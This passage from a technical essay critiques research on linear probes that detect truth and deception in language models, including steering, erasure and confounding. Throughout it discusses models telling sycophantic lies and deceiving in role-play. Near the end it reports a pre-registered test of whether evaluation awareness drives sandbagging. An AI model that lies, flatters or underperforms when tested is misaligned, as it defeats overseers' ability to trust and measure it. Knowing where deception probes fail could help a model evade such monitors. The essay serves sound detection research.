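| Joint probe, tested on an eleventh dataset | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| New probe on one dataset after removing u | 1.00 | 1.00 |
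| New probe after removing u, companion equal in both classes | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A joint probe works well on its own ten training datasets whether they share a concept or each involves a separate one. If the concepts are separate, the probe is the average of ten unrelated directions, and each is still strong enough after averaging to classify its own dataset. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires testing the probe on a dataset it was not trained on. There, a shared concept helps because it adds up across the training datasets, while the other features that accompany it in each one average out.

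The within-source test is informative only if the researcher also balances the companion within the source. Erasure has the same limitation, and it is hard to carry out because nobody knows u exactly. If the first explanation is true and a researcher removes the joint probe's direction instead of u, much of u will remain, because the joint probe's direction points partly along the companions. The last row would then be 0.87, which would look like evidence for separate concepts.

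### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They collected five types of statements: those true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a fictional world, or as ethical judgments. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others.

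A shared template could explain part of this. For four of the types, Gemini-3-Pro wrote true statements and then rewrote them as false ones under similar instructions, so traces of the rewriting could help a probe on all four. The ethical examples come from an older collection and have a different format, in which the assistant calls an action wrong or not wrong. Transfer to and from those examples is therefore better evidence that a probe has learned something general.

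The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie, one of which was sycophantic. In the sycophantic lies, the model first answers a science question on its own. It then sees the question again with a biography of an expert who prefers a different answer, and switches to that answer. The honest examples have the same biography and question, but the expert prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it.

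This design holds a lot constant, but every lie follows a disagreement with the user and every honest answer follows an agreement. A probe trained on these data could detect the disagreement instead of the lie, and would then be useless on plain statements. Examples in which the user disagrees and the model doesn't give in would separate lying from disagreement. They should be easy to find, because the model gave in only 8.5% of the time.

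Ying and colleagues built the expectation-inverted lies by putting true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled the true statements as lies because the user expects a falsehood after that instruction. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

The labels account for much of that inversion. If the probe had learned factual truth perfectly, it would have learned it with the sign reversed and scored near 0 on the other data. A score of 0.28 means the probe gave the true statement the higher "lie" score in 72% of pairs. Whether the probe failed to detect lies depends on whether a true statement that breaks an instruction to deceive counts as a lie, which many people would dispute.

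### One probe for every domain

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all ten of their domains, including three existing deception benchmarks, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But they tested the joint probe on held-out examples from the same ten domains, and the small model above reaches 0.96 on that test without any general concept.

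The expectation-inverted data make the result harder to interpret. False statements count as lies elsewhere in the training data, but after the dishonest instruction, true ones do. A probe that uses only factual truth can't classify both correctly. Adding a term for the instruction doesn't help, because it shifts the scores of true and false statements equally. The joint probe must therefore use something else, which could be a general feature other than truth, such as whether a statement violates what the conversation calls for. It could also be a separate direction that matters only after that instruction, in which case the probe has fitted each source individually.

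Al Zami and colleagues ran the more informative test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five datasets from Liars' Bench and one set of honest and dishonest instructions. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth, or 0.915 without the dataset in which the model denies hazardous knowledge. Joint training therefore helps on unseen datasets, which is evidence for a common component. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides similar evidence, since a few components of the role-play data were enough for good transfer.

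However, that common component does not have to be deception. When the hazardous-knowledge dataset was excluded, the detector that transferred best in Al Zami and colleagues' comparison scored 0.936. It was the difference between flatterers and critics, and none of the characters used to build it was included to represent deception.

Mixing kinds of lie in a probe's training data doesn't always help. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added examples of fabrication, omission or exaggeration to the training data of a probe for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, either one kind at a time or all three together. The mixture was not the best option on any of the four test datasets, at either of the two layers tested. However, all three kinds came from one collection, DolusChat, so mixing them would not average out confounds common to the whole collection.

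Most of Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on denials of hazardous knowledge. They infer that the model represents such denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications, but acknowledge that the gap between their training and test data probably contributed. The wording of the denials is a simpler explanation, as it was for the similar inversion on Llama.

### Erasing the general directions first

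To find the specific directions, Ying and colleagues use a procedure called stratified INLP. INLP, or iterative null-space projection, trains a probe, projects its direction out of the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. The stratified version has two stages:

1. Train probes on all domains together and remove their directions one after another. Then do the same for smaller groups of domains that still have something in common.
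2. On the remaining activations, run INLP on each domain separately.

The first direction from stage 1 classified every domain with accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, and the next few also did well. The directions from stage 2 were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance in the others. Ying and colleagues take this as constructive evidence that general and specific truth directions coexist.

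Finding several accurate directions doesn't show that a model has several representations. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true difference between the classes, projecting it out leaves √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 87% of that difference, which the next probe can detect. Five perpendicular probes could therefore be five imperfect estimates of the same difference. LEACE would need to delete only one direction to remove it.

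Confounding would also produce directions like those from stage 2. The procedure first removes whatever the domains have in common, so the remaining directions could hardly transfer between domains. They might represent specific kinds of truth, or quirks of wording that separate true from false statements in one dataset. Testing them on new statements of the same type from a different author would help distinguish these explanations.

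Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time. Probes for the other types remained almost perfect in their own domains but lost transfer to some of the others. This rules out a single direction as the only basis for all five types. The result is consistent with partly overlapping concepts, but also with one concept that is correlated with a different feature in each dataset.

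Another of their results sounds more explanatory than it is. They predict transfer from the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A is the probe under test, w_B is a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. But it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since w_B ranks those data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores agree with w_B's will also do well. The measure compares directions better than the ordinary cosine does, but it doesn't show whether two probes agree because of truth or because of a companion.

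Comparing base and chat models is more informative. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. If both versions processed the same transcripts, the dataset alone cannot explain the drop, so post-training must have changed how the model represents something in them. That something could be sycophantic lying itself, as Ying and colleagues believe, or a feature that occurs alongside it, such as agreement with the user.

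### Probes matched to a kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested their proposal to build a separate probe for each kind of deception. For each of 16 kinds, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, they wrote honest and deceptive instructions and trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes on 34 general ways of phrasing the contrast between honesty and deception. The table shows average AUROCs over ten deception datasets.

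| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| Single best probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The third row uses the test labels to choose a probe, so part of its gain comes from picking the best of 16. If the probes' scores on a dataset varied with a standard deviation of 0.06 for reasons unrelated to the kind of deception, the best of 16 would beat their average by about 0.11. A fairer comparison would also use the test labels to pick the best general phrasing for each dataset.

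Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the choice of best probe was luck by selecting it on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The selected probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the ranking is more stable than chance on new examples from the same dataset. But as with Noël's prompts, a probe's wording can consistently suit a dataset even when the probe and the dataset are about different kinds of deception.

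Their second check addresses this better. They had a language model write test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds, worded differently from the training instructions. The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases. Random rankings would average 3 and reach 8 or more only about once in 200 tries, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But in these scenarios the model is prompted either to engage in the behavior or not to, so a probe that only recognizes the meaning of the instruction would pass too.

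The training data have the same weakness. As in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data, the two classes differ only in the instruction. The probe never reads the last five tokens of the answer. Natarajan and colleagues say that such probes detect deceptive intent, but in these data the labels for intent and instruction are identical.

The 16 probes also fell into only four groups by the correlation of their scores. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so the model evidently doesn't have a separate direction for every item on the list. It may still have a few, since the standard probe scored 0.374 on one MASK dataset in which the model lies about facts it knows, while the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

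Al Zami and colleagues show how to test whether such a gain is specific. They added ten roles designed around denying or admitting knowledge to an existing set of honest and deceptive characters, which raised the average AUROC by 0.101. When they made similar additions to random sets of roles, about one in six gained as much. Researchers should credit a probe's design only if the probe outperforms randomly widened ones.

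### Steering with a mixed direction

Researchers often hope to settle such questions by intervening on the model. One method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. If the model's behavior changes as predicted, the direction affects something the model uses.

Marks and Tegmark give the classic case for it. They gave LLaMA-2-13B statements that translated a Spanish word and had it label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE", while adding a probe's direction to the model's activations at the end of the statement, or subtracting it. The table shows the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse.

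| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changes whether the model labels statements about translations true or false, which is strong evidence that the direction contains something the model uses across topics. The difference of means was much better at changing these labels than logistic regression, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. Part of that advantage may come from the size of the intervention. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move the probe's output from its value for the average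 false statement to its value for the average true one. Under this scaling, the difference of means keeps its full length, while any other direction gets that length multiplied by its cosine with the difference of means.

The third row weakens the case for using steering as evidence that a direction represents truth. That direction came from nonfactual text, yet it moved the model most of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable text. Steering on the negated statements would be a better test. The correlation is reversed there, so a probability direction should push the answers the wrong way.

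In the original worked example, steering with the confounded probe's vector, u + 2.4v, succeeds whether the model's answer depends only on the concept direction u or only on the source direction v. If the answer depends only on u, adding the vector moves the activation by 1 along u, so the answer changes exactly as much as it would from adding u alone. If the answer depends only on v, the vector moves the activation by 2.4 along v, which produces 80% of the source's full effect.

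Comparing the result with random directions doesn't solve this. In 5,120 dimensions, a random vector of the same length, 2.6, typically moves the activation by only 0.04 along u, so the confounded direction easily outperforms it.

For example, Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama in 27 role-plays in which the model has an awkward fact to hide. Adding their main persona direction reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random directions had no such effect. But this is one of the persona directions that failed at the same layer on identically worded replies. Al Zami and colleagues think the steering probably works by changing the speaking style, since the steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters.

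Ying and colleagues also used their directions to steer Llama-8B on factual questions. On average, the specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 1.05, and the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. That would be consistent with a joint probe that had fitted every source separately, but the effects are too small to be strong evidence.

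### Erasing a direction

The opposite intervention is to remove a property and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT predicted words. Without removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
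|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The third row is the best argument for the method. A probe can easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information doesn't hurt the model's predictions, so they evidently don't depend on it at that layer. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions.

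A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the removed directions may also carry other properties. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the model the correct label back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the directions for grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

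Kumar and colleagues derived the same problem from their proof that a probe can use a confounder it doesn't need. If the confounder is a feature of the model's task, projecting out the probe's direction mixes the task's features with the concept's, and later rounds cannot undo the mixing. In their experiments, a classifier that did not use the concept at all either started using it after INLP or became less accurate. They therefore single out amnesic probing as unreliable, because it treats a loss of accuracy as evidence that the model used the concept.

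In the worked example, erasing the confounded probe's direction can reverse the conclusion. The erasure removes 85% of the answer's signal if the model's answer depends only on the source, but 15% if it depends only on the concept. In the first case, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model relies heavily on the concept.

Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention supports a claim about how it changes the output on the prompts tested, but does not identify the mechanism or show that the effect extends to new prompts. Interventions therefore need the same crossed datasets as probes. Measuring a second behavior that should depend only on the companion also helps. For example, steering along a pure lie direction should change whether the model lies without making it sound like a spin doctor.

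### A steering test with criteria fixed in advance

A small pre-registered experiment from 2026 used several of these precautions to test whether evaluation awareness causes sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data presented each question as a test and as ordinary use, in both benchmark and natural formats. The test and ordinary-use versions in each pair differed only in a short phrase announcing the context.

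At layer 24, the difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out questions with the same phrases, but only 0.635 on new phrases in matching formats, which was no better than controls such as prompt length and random directions. The headline figure for new phrases, about 0.81, understates this drop. The direction did better on new phrases at layers 8 and 12, with AUROCs of 0.910 and 0.898.

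This pattern is better explained by confounding than by the model having several concepts of evaluation. If the model represented each way of announcing a test separately at every layer, the direction should have failed at the earlier layers too. At layer 24, the direction apparently tracked the particular phrases. Choosing the layer by its score on held-out questions would have led to the wrong one. The experiment had a rule for choosing the layer by transfer instead, which moved the main steering test to layer 12 before there were any steering results.

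The criteria for a causal effect were also set beforehand: steering had to change accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in the predicted direction, and by significantly more than 24 random directions of the same length. At layer 12, accuracy changed by only 1.77 points, and the comparison with random directions gave a p-value of 0.20. At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but opposite to the prediction, and random directions had effects just as large. Without the controls, a change of this size might have been mistaken for a causal effect.

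The steering behind the negative result at layer 12 barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so stronger steering might have had an effect. The model was also sandbagging because its prompt told it to, which didn't require it to recognize that it was being tested. The direction could therefore represent evaluation awareness without affecting this behavior. A more informative experiment would use a model that underperforms only when it recognizes a test.
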